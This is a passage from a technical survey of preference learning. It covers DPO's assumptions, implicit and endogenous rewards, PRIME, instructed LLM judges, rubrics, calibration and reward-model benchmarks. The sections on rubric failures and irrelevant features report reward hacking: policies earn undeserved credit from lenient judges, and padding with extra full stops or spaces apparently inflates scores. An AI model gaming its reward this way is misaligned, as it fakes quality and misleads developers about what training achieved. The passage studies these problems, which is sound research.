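The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable. If the log-probability of the chosen response drops from −52 to −55 and that of the rejected one from −58 to −68, the rewards are −0.3 and −1.0, and the loss is again 0.40. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones nobody has labelled. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists several studies in which DPO failed to make the chosen responses more probable. One remedy adds an ordinary next-token loss on those responses. Another penalises the policy when their probability fails to rise, but it has shortcomings similar to DPO's.

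In the first experiments, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement learning policy. People preferred DPO's summaries to the reinforcement learning policy's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rate against human-written summaries was 36% for DPO and 26% for the reinforcement learning policy. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

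### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO, like a scalar reward model, cannot represent cyclic preferences. The reference model must also give every response nonzero probability, or the ratio would be undefined.

A less obvious assumption is that the policy can represent any distribution the formula requires. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log ratio can express any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, but their proof allows the policy to be any distribution. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, which limits the distributions it can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and raising the first response's probability always lowers the second's.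 Before training, all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

| Comparisons of responses 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1 | Probabilities after DPO | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |

In the second row, most labels compare the first response with the third. The policy fits those labels by raising the probability of the first response, and the best response becomes the least likely of the three. A scalar reward model with an independent score for each response would order them correctly in both cases. Large language models are far more flexible than this policy, but they have to fit vastly more responses.

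The labels must also cover the responses that the policy might learn to produce. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a reference model that writes only a good response or a slightly worse one, so the dataset never contains a third response that people strongly dislike. A policy can improve its DPO loss on the two labelled responses and still put most of its probability on the third. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would write the third response during training and the reward model would score it, although the score might be wrong.

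### In what sense a preference model exists

After DPO training, the policy and the reference model together assign any response a score, called its implicit reward. The scores of two responses to the same prompt give a predicted probability that people prefer one to the other. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the implicit reward has a fixed zero, which means that training left the response's probability unchanged. But the derivation of DPO drops a term that depends only on the prompt, so implicit rewards do not show which of two answers to different prompts is better.

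*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a policy is always the optimum of its own implicit reward under the KL penalty, and that this reward exists only once training is over. The first point holds even for a policy trained without any preference labels. The mathematics therefore guarantees that the reward exists, but not that it predicts people's choices well, which has to be tested.

The tests so far mostly favour explicit models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, used a DPO policy based on Llama 3.1 as a scorer. It averaged 55.4, against 68.0 for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 with the same base model. The two had different training data, so the gap is not due only to how they compute the reward. *AgentRM* (2025) compared explicit models, implicit models and instructed judges on tasks in which a language model acts over many steps,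 and the explicit models did best. An implicit score also takes more compute, because it normally requires a pass through two language models.

### Rewards for single steps

Implicit rewards have one practical advantage over a single score for the whole response. Since log ratios add up token by token, a developer can read off a reward for any token or step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed what the running total after $t$ steps means:

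$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;y_{\le t}\right]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. If half the continuations end with a reward of 1 and half with 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, while the running total is 0.62 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.97 if $\beta$ is 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. With a small $\beta$, a step keeps a high value as long as some continuations succeed. The reward for a step is the change in the running total.

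Implicit reward models can be trained without labels for individual steps. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, each solution labelled only as right or wrong. These models chose better solutions than a model trained on step labels from sampled continuations, a method that took about 39 times as much computation. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve the models further.

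Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these rewards for reinforcement learning, in a method called PRIME. The policy and the implicit reward model start as copies of the same language model, so at first every token has a reward of zero. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers, or runs tests if the solution is code, and discards problems that were too easy or too hard.
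3. The implicit reward model trains on the results and supplies a reward for every token.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards combined with the results of the checks.

After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on the results of the checks and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 without it, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it needed about half the time overall.

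Cui and colleagues found it important to keep updating the reward model as the policy trained. A reward model trained in advance and left unchanged became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses the model had learned from, while models that kept learning became more accurate. Using a copy of the starting policy as the initial reward model also worked better than using one trained on 500,000 extra examples, perhaps because the copy learned only from the current policy's own solutions.

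PRIME is only loosely a preference model. Its labels record whether an answer is correct rather than which answer people prefer, and its reward model is a separate copy of the policy. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only for tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes. The paper's method instead trains its step rewards by comparing whole attempts at a task, with a DPO-like loss.

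### Rewards in ordinary language models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that preference labels are unnecessary, because next-token training already puts a usable reward into a language model. They treat the authors of the training text as experts who were pursuing some unknown reward, and ask which reward would best explain what they wrote. Recovering a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues prove that a model trained on next-token prediction already solves one version of this problem. The reward for a complete response is

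$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model, $\alpha$ is a constant and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A response therefore scores highly if the model considers it probable. A DPO reward measures how far preference training has changed a response's probability, whereas this one, which Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward, is the log-probability itself.

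On RM-Bench, the implicit model chose the better response 70.2% of the time. The best trained reward model tested scored 70.1%, and the best instructed judge using the same language model scored 64.6%. The implicit model outscored the trained one on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but not on mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%). Li and colleagues describe these results as initial. The language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained it on preferences, so the test does not isolate what next-token prediction contributes. Trained reward models have also improved, with Skywork-Reward-V2 scoring 82.6% on the same benchmark.

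Instructions can change this reward. It agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences when the prompt described an academic setting, but with only 30.4% when the prompt was about entertainment. Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a mathematics model, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. A second round of training, using the reward contained in the new policy, would bring no further improvement because the new policy is already optimal for that reward.

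The theory assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal under the reward that matters. But much text on the internet is common without being good, and a frequent misconception can be more probable than its correction. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify its biases, and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

In *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, Liang, Li and colleagues use the model's hidden states, rather than its token probabilities, to judge whether an answer is correct. They think confidence estimates from token probabilities are often miscalibrated.

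### Why implicit and explicit rewards generalise differently

The difference between token probabilities and hidden states also seems to explain why DPO rewards often do worse than explicit ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the two kinds of reward model, changing only the reward formula. In its simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses expressing agreement, labelled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement, labelled as rejected. They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models, then tested them on the original responses and on paraphrases.

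| Responses | Prompts | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | New | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | From training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to prefer the original wording of agreement, and almost always scored paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

The cause is how training updates each kind of model. Training an explicit model on a pair raises the score of any new response whose hidden state is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Hidden states largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response also rises. An implicit model can raise a response's reward only by making that response's specific tokens more probable, which makes other tokens in the same positions less probable.

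Suppose the reference model answers a question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%, and labellers chose "Yes" over "No". An update that adds one to the network's output for "Yes" and subtracts one from its output for "No" gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 75.7% | 0.04 |
| Sure | 30% | 16.7% | −0.06 |
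| No | 10% | 2.0% | −0.16 |
| Nope | 10% | 5.6% | −0.06 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", yet its reward has fallen by exactly as much as that of "Nope", so the model has learned nothing about which of the two people would prefer. The paper proves that this always happens with one-token responses if the hidden states stay fixed, so the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50%. In longer responses, interactions between tokens can raise the reward of responses similar in meaning to the rejected one, so accuracy can fall below chance.

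The researchers also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
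| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The gap on paraphrases and translations is about six points here, far smaller than in the artificial test, and the explicit models lose accuracy too. The implicit models do worse even on new chat responses of the same kind, which share meanings with the training responses more often than exact wording. They do ten points better than the explicit models when the subject changes from chat to mathematics and code. The last row also counts as a tie under a change of subject, but only because neither kind of model does much better than guessing. The paper does not explain why implicit models can be better on a new subject.

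An older explanation for the gap was that an implicit model has a harder job because it must write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. Each prompt described a network, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. On new networks, the implicit model identified the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%, although the implicit model never produced a valid route when asked to write one.

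The policy could recognise valid routes without being able to write them because its reward depends on relative changes in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.7 means that training has made a valid route about 1,100 times as probable relative to an invalid one as it was before. If the valid route's original probability was one in $10^{20}$, it will still almost never appear. Yuan and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where being good at selecting solutions did not make their models better at writing them.

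Further experiments ruled out two other possible causes of the problem: implicit models' use of the hidden states of unfinished responses, and the reference model. The proofs assume simplified conditions and, according to the paper, other factors probably contribute. Explicit models also gave larger score differences between responses, relative to the overall spread of their scores, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

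### Policies that still rank the rejected response higher

A policy can have a higher implicit reward for the chosen response and still be less likely to write it than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It was below 60% on common preference datasets for most of the models they tested, including some trained with DPO and some with RLHF. On one dataset, four of the models trained with these methods scored between 40% and 42%, so they usually gave the rejected response the higher probability. Length explains part of this, because people tend to choose longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. With a correction for length, the four models scored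 53% or 54%.

Suppose the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −102 and −52, respectively. After training, the log-probabilities are −98 and −55. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.3, as in the first example, so a test of the implicit reward would count the pair as correct. But the rejected response is still $e^{43}$ times as probable as the chosen one.

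Chen and colleagues prove how low the DPO loss on a pair must fall before the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is higher than for the preferred one by $c$, the loss has to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.44 for $c = 6$, not far below the starting value of 0.69, but 0.007 for $c = 50$. In training runs on HH-RLHF, DPO mostly widened the gap for pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings.

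They also calculated the ranking accuracy of a policy that optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly, and the median was 93% to 99% for the same four models. These figures are probably overestimates, because when every rater chose the same response, the calculation treats the preference as almost certain, so the ideal policy can overturn nearly any ranking by the reference model.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines cases where even the best policy for the RLHF objective would rank the rejected response higher, as with the long response above. If the true difference in reward is 0.7, RLHF's optimum leaves the log-probabilities 43 apart in favour of the rejected response, because the KL penalty for a larger change would outweigh the gain in reward. With a single label for the pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the chosen response, so no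 finite gap minimises it. The two methods then have different optima, and DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF optimum already favours the chosen response. If the pair had many labels, split 67 to 33, DPO would have the same optimum as RLHF, but most datasets have only one label per pair.

The endogenous reward of Li and colleagues ranks responses to the same prompt by their probability. Chen and colleagues measured the same ranking in models before preference training and found low accuracy on nearly all of their datasets. The endogenous reward's 70.2% on RM-Bench may therefore depend on the model and the benchmark.

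Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a policy's quality. A policy rarely writes either response in a labelled pair, and users care about the response it does write. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses rose together early in training. Later, as the policy moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses less often.

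## Implicit models: instructed language models used as judges

A general language model needs only a suitable prompt to act as a preference model. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses a prompt with an introduction to the task, sometimes a few solved examples, a Reddit post with two summaries, and the ending "Preferred Response=". The most likely next token, "1" or "2", is the judgement. The criteria can be changed by editing the prompt, without new labels or training.

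The best prompt in these experiments gave detailed rating instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. With it, the largest judge agreed with 78.0% of human choices between summaries, compared with 76.1% for a prompt that only asked which was better. Solved examples did not help here, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. The judge's size mattered more, since with the best prompt a medium-sized version of the same model reached 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. The test included only pairs on which the human annotators were confident, so agreement on all pairs would probably be lower.

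### Reading the answer

Developers can read a judge's answer as a chosen option, a written score or the probability of an answer token. A chosen option, such as "the first response is better", is easy to extract from any model's text but doesn't show how close the decision was. A written score, such as 7 out of 10, lets the judge assess one response at a time, but whole-number scores produce many ties.

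Token probabilities contain more information. For a comparison, a program takes the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to one. For a score, it computes the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

Suppose a judge gives a response a 20% chance of a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and gives another response chances of 40%, 50% and 10% for the same scores. The most likely written score is 7 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 7.1 and 6.7. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

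Reasoning makes the probabilities less informative, because the written reasoning usually names a winner and the probability of the matching token then rises to nearly 1. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the first major use of AI feedback in training a chat assistant, limited all such probabilities to between 40% and 60% for this reason. A training target of 60% corresponds to a reward model score gap of 0.41, while 99% corresponds to 4.6. Without the limit, the trained policy gave more extreme responses.

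### Order effects

A judge's answer can depend on which response comes first. Suppose it prefers response A with probability 0.80 when A is shown first and 0.55 when A is shown second. The usual remedy is to average the two:

$$\frac{0.80+0.55}{2}=0.675$$

Response B gets the remaining 0.325. Both orders favour A here, so a program that read only the chosen option would miss the effect of order. If the second probability were 0.40, the two verdicts would contradict each other and the average would be 0.60. A judge that always picked the response shown first would average 0.5, correctly showing that its verdicts contain no information about quality. Averaging over both orders doubles the number of judgements.

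In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders. The largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest judge nearly always favoured the summary shown first, while the two smaller judges favoured the one shown second.

Newer judges are still affected by the order in which they see the answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen3.8 family. Without averaging over both orders, its accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on a benchmark of policy answers and by 8.8 points on RM-Bench.

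### Direct and distilled feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared human feedback with two uses of an instructed judge: direct scoring of the policy's responses, and distillation, in which the judge's labels train a separate reward model. Every policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2, then trained a policy with each. The judge for direct scoring was the smallest PaLM 2, so for a fair comparison they also ran distillation with labels from that model. Human evaluators ranked the responses. The last column gives the estimated win rate if both policies' responses had been equally long.

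| Task | Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Summaries | Small judge, distilled, against starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries | Small judge, direct, against starting policy | 74% | 65% |
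| Summaries | Small judge, direct against distilled | 60% | 56% |

Training on AI labels worked as well as training on human labels in two tasks. In a third, evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices between summaries less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%), so predicting those choices more accurately did not lead to a better policy. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

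Feedback taken directly from a judge worked better than feedback from a reward model trained on the preferences of a judge of the same size. One likely reason is that a reward model reproduces the judge's preferences imperfectly. Another is that it is trained on the starting policy's responses, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. An instructed judge doesn't depend on such a dataset, though its judgments of unusual responses can still be wrong. Direct feedback takes more compute during training because the judge has to process every new response.

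*Constitutional AI* is an example of distillation. A language model, instructed by a "constitution" of written principles, compared pairs of responses for harmlessness and produced 182,831 labels. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained an ordinary reward model on the mixture. They then trained the policy against this numerical explicit model, not directly against the language model's judgments.

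These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and judges have since improved greatly. In 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor used their 27-billion-parameter judge directly to train a small policy on mathematics. The judge had no reference answers and output the probability that each final answer was correct. The policy's score on a test of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 75.5%, compared with 76.9% for training with the correct answers and 72.8% for random rewards. This is good evidence that direct judging can work for correctness, but correctness is easier to define than preference.

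### Principles and rubrics

The prompt can also include criteria for the judge to apply. *Constitutional AI* used 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison produced a more robust reward model than using the same one every time.

Rubrics can give a judge criteria specific to each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a list of criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, based on a reference answer. Each criterion was classed as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In one version of the method, the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and a program divided the weight of the criteria met by the total weight of all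 the criteria.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. Suppose a response quotes the patient's data, calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it. It meets one essential criterion and one important one, so its reward is 1.7/5.3 = 0.32. Another important criterion requires the response to show the calculation and mention the lower, safer dose. If the judge overlooks the second requirement, the reward for the same dangerous advice rises to 0.45.

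The version that worked best did not add up criteria at all. The judge read the rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that scored responses without a rubric, this improved the policy's results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A smaller experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

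| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more. The advantage of rubrics is probably somewhat overstated, since HealthBench also grades with rubrics. However, policies trained with rubrics also improved on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms.

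Rubrics are also useful where answers can be checked automatically. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Where rubrics fail

Splitting a judgement into criteria does not make the judge reliable on each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models from different companies. The table gives errors as a share of all criteria.

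| Judge | Wrongly marked as met, medicine | Wrongly marked as unmet, medicine | Wrongly marked as met, science | Wrongly marked as unmet, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All four judges were too lenient more often than too strict. Leniency is more harmful in training because the policy can learn to earn undeserved credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge for medical questions, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, as in the bicarbonate example, credited something the response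 did not state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Using a better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong models preferred the trained policy's responses for 85.8% of prompts when they graded by the rubric. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's responses for 78.4% of prompts. Training had made responses more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence that this imbalance explains the results is correlational. The evaluators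 were also language models, although they agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

Newer methods address both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to tailor its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to find and repair defects in the rubrics before training begins.

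### Policies that judge themselves

In self-rewarding, the policy judges its own responses, so developers need no second model. In a simple case from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge for helpful dialogue was an unchanged copy of the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's 66% of the time. Self-rewarding can work because a model may recognise a better answer more reliably than it writes one.

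Large developers now also use instructed language models as judges. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses by following rubrics. Moonshot's Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics.

When a policy judges its own responses, its errors also affect the judgments. If it has learned a false claim, it will tend to favor responses that repeat it. The standard can also drift if the judge is updated along with the policy, whereas a frozen copy at least keeps the standard fixed.

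Judges may also favour their own outputs over those of other models, a bias that Pan and colleagues list alongside order effects as a weakness of AI feedback. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus distorts comparisons with other models' responses but cancels out when all the candidates are its own. Even then, it may favour the candidate with the most typical wording. Using judges from several model families, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for evaluation, makes the result less dependent on one model's biases.

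### Irrelevant features

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a tendency to favour long or flattering answers, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Averaging the scores from repeated judgements reduces the random error but not the bias. Reinforcement learning can raise the score by increasing $B$ while true quality stays the same.

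Some of these features are trivial. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite a 2025 paper showing that a single token can fool a judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, policies trained with reward models often added extra full stops or spaces to the ends of their summaries, possibly because this raised their scores. The researchers removed these characters before human evaluation. A program can remove known tricks of this kind, but its rules can't cover every string that might influence a judge.

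### Overconfidence and calibration

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers it judges are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers that it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct should be correct. Instructed judges tend to be overconfident, which matters when developers use the probabilities as rewards or compare scores across prompts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's remedy has three parts. They replace the language model's usual output with a trained layer that gives a probability for each of a list of options. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. Finally, they correct the averaged probability $p$ with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

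$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

They fitted these numbers on 1,024 mathematics answers labelled as correct or incorrect, then left them unchanged while the policy trained. In separate tests on fixed datasets, about 100 labels were enough. The plain judge in the table uses the same underlying model, averaging and correction. Its probabilities come from ordinary answer tokens.

| | Plain judge | Judge with the trained layer |
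|---|---|---|
| Fitted $a$ and $b$ | 0.718 and −0.799 | 1.036 and −0.556 |
| Corrected value of a raw probability of 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Calibration error during policy training | 0.141 | 0.074 |
| Policy's score on 500 mathematics problems | 75.5% | 76.8% |

The new layer halved the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. It is still unclear whether the layer trains a better policy, because the difference of 1.3 points is within the margin of error and each method had only one training run. The difference may be small partly because the policy's eight answers to a problem were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups, where better judgement could help little.

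The correction also depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. Only 36% of the answers used to fit it were correct. In the main training run, where the policy could solve most problems at least half the time, both judges gave probabilities that were too low on average. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on problems that the starting model usually failed, the improved judge's probabilities averaged 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. They suggest refitting the correction on about 100 answers to hard problems. For code, new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but a judge that does not run the code will still miss some bugs.

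With this remedy, the judge is still an implicit preference model by Jiang and colleagues' definition, although its new output layer resembles that of a scalar reward model. Averaging over orders involves no training, and the two-number correction cannot change which of two answers scores higher. The new layer is trained, but on general decisions instead of preferences or rewards. If developers trained it on preference labels, the judge would become a numerical explicit model.

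### Whose preferences the judge represents

A reward model trained on human labels learns the preferences of an identifiable group, such as the 40 or so contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired. An instructed judge's preferences come instead from the text it was trained on, any later training by its developers, and the prompt. They are best understood as a proxy for the preferences of people in general, as the model has learned to represent them.

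Text and ordinary instruction training can provide much of this knowledge. The PaLM 2 judges had not been trained with reinforcement learning, yet the largest matched 78% of people's confident choices between summaries. But some groups write far more of the available text than others, so "people in general" is not a fair sample of humanity. Most current chat models have also been trained on preference labels, so a judge's choices can reflect the tastes of annotators its user knows nothing about.

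Telling a language model to judge from a broader viewpoint does not give it knowledge of that viewpoint. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested a judge told to choose what was best for humanity. Nobody had collected humanity's preferences on the questions, so the judge's answers reflected what the model had learned about humanity's interests. A reward model trained to discourage particular undesirable traits was better at recognising those traits than models trained on more general feedback.

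The difference matters most when developers need the preferences of a particular group. A hospital could instruct a judge to favour the explanations its patients would find clearest, but the judge's choices would still be predictions, which the hospital would need to check by asking some of those patients.

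## How agreement with human judgement is measured

Researchers usually test a preference model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it agrees with the label. They use held-out comparisons, which the model did not see in training. For a model that gives scores, accuracy over $n$ comparisons is

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})>r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

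where the term in the sum is 1 if the chosen response $y_w$ scores higher than the rejected one $y_l$, and 0 otherwise. For a judge that compares two responses, its verdict takes the place of the scores. Guessing gets 50%.

Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. Accuracy counts the first comparison as a full success, although the scores differ by only 0.01, and the second as one failure, however large the gap.

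Accuracy also does not measure calibration. It applies only to responses like those in the test, and a policy in training may write quite different ones.

### How benchmarks fix the right answer

The research institute Ai2 released *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in 2024. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, often with a verifiable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a false statement. Three of the five best models in the launch results were language models trained with DPO. Scalar models later overtook them, and the best now score around 95%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

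Liu, Yao and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind often pair a response from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a preference model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. For RM-Bench, the same model, GPT-4o, wrote most of the right and wrong answers. The wrong chat answers contain deliberate factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. Unit tests determine which code is correct, and known solutions determine which mathematics answers are correct.

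Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three "easy" ones the right answer has the richer style, in three "normal" ones the styles match, and in three "hard" ones the wrong answer has the richer style. The table combines results from Liu, Yao and colleagues with later ones that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces.

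| Scalar model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The 2024 model had the best average score of the nearly 40 models tested, yet it did worse than guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. On hard comparisons in mathematics, it was right only 28.4% of the time. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard comparisons has since narrowed from 42 points to 22, but style still affects the result. Scoring correctness and verbosity separately did not solve the problem either. When Liu, Yao and colleagues tested a 340-billion-parameter model that does this, its correctness scores clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions.

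In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two kinds of label. The first is 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The second comes from questions with checkable answers. Four language models each answered every question 32 times, and programs marked each answer right or wrong. The wrong answers are the models' own mistakes, so they resemble the errors a reward model has to score in training more closely than deliberately inserted errors do.

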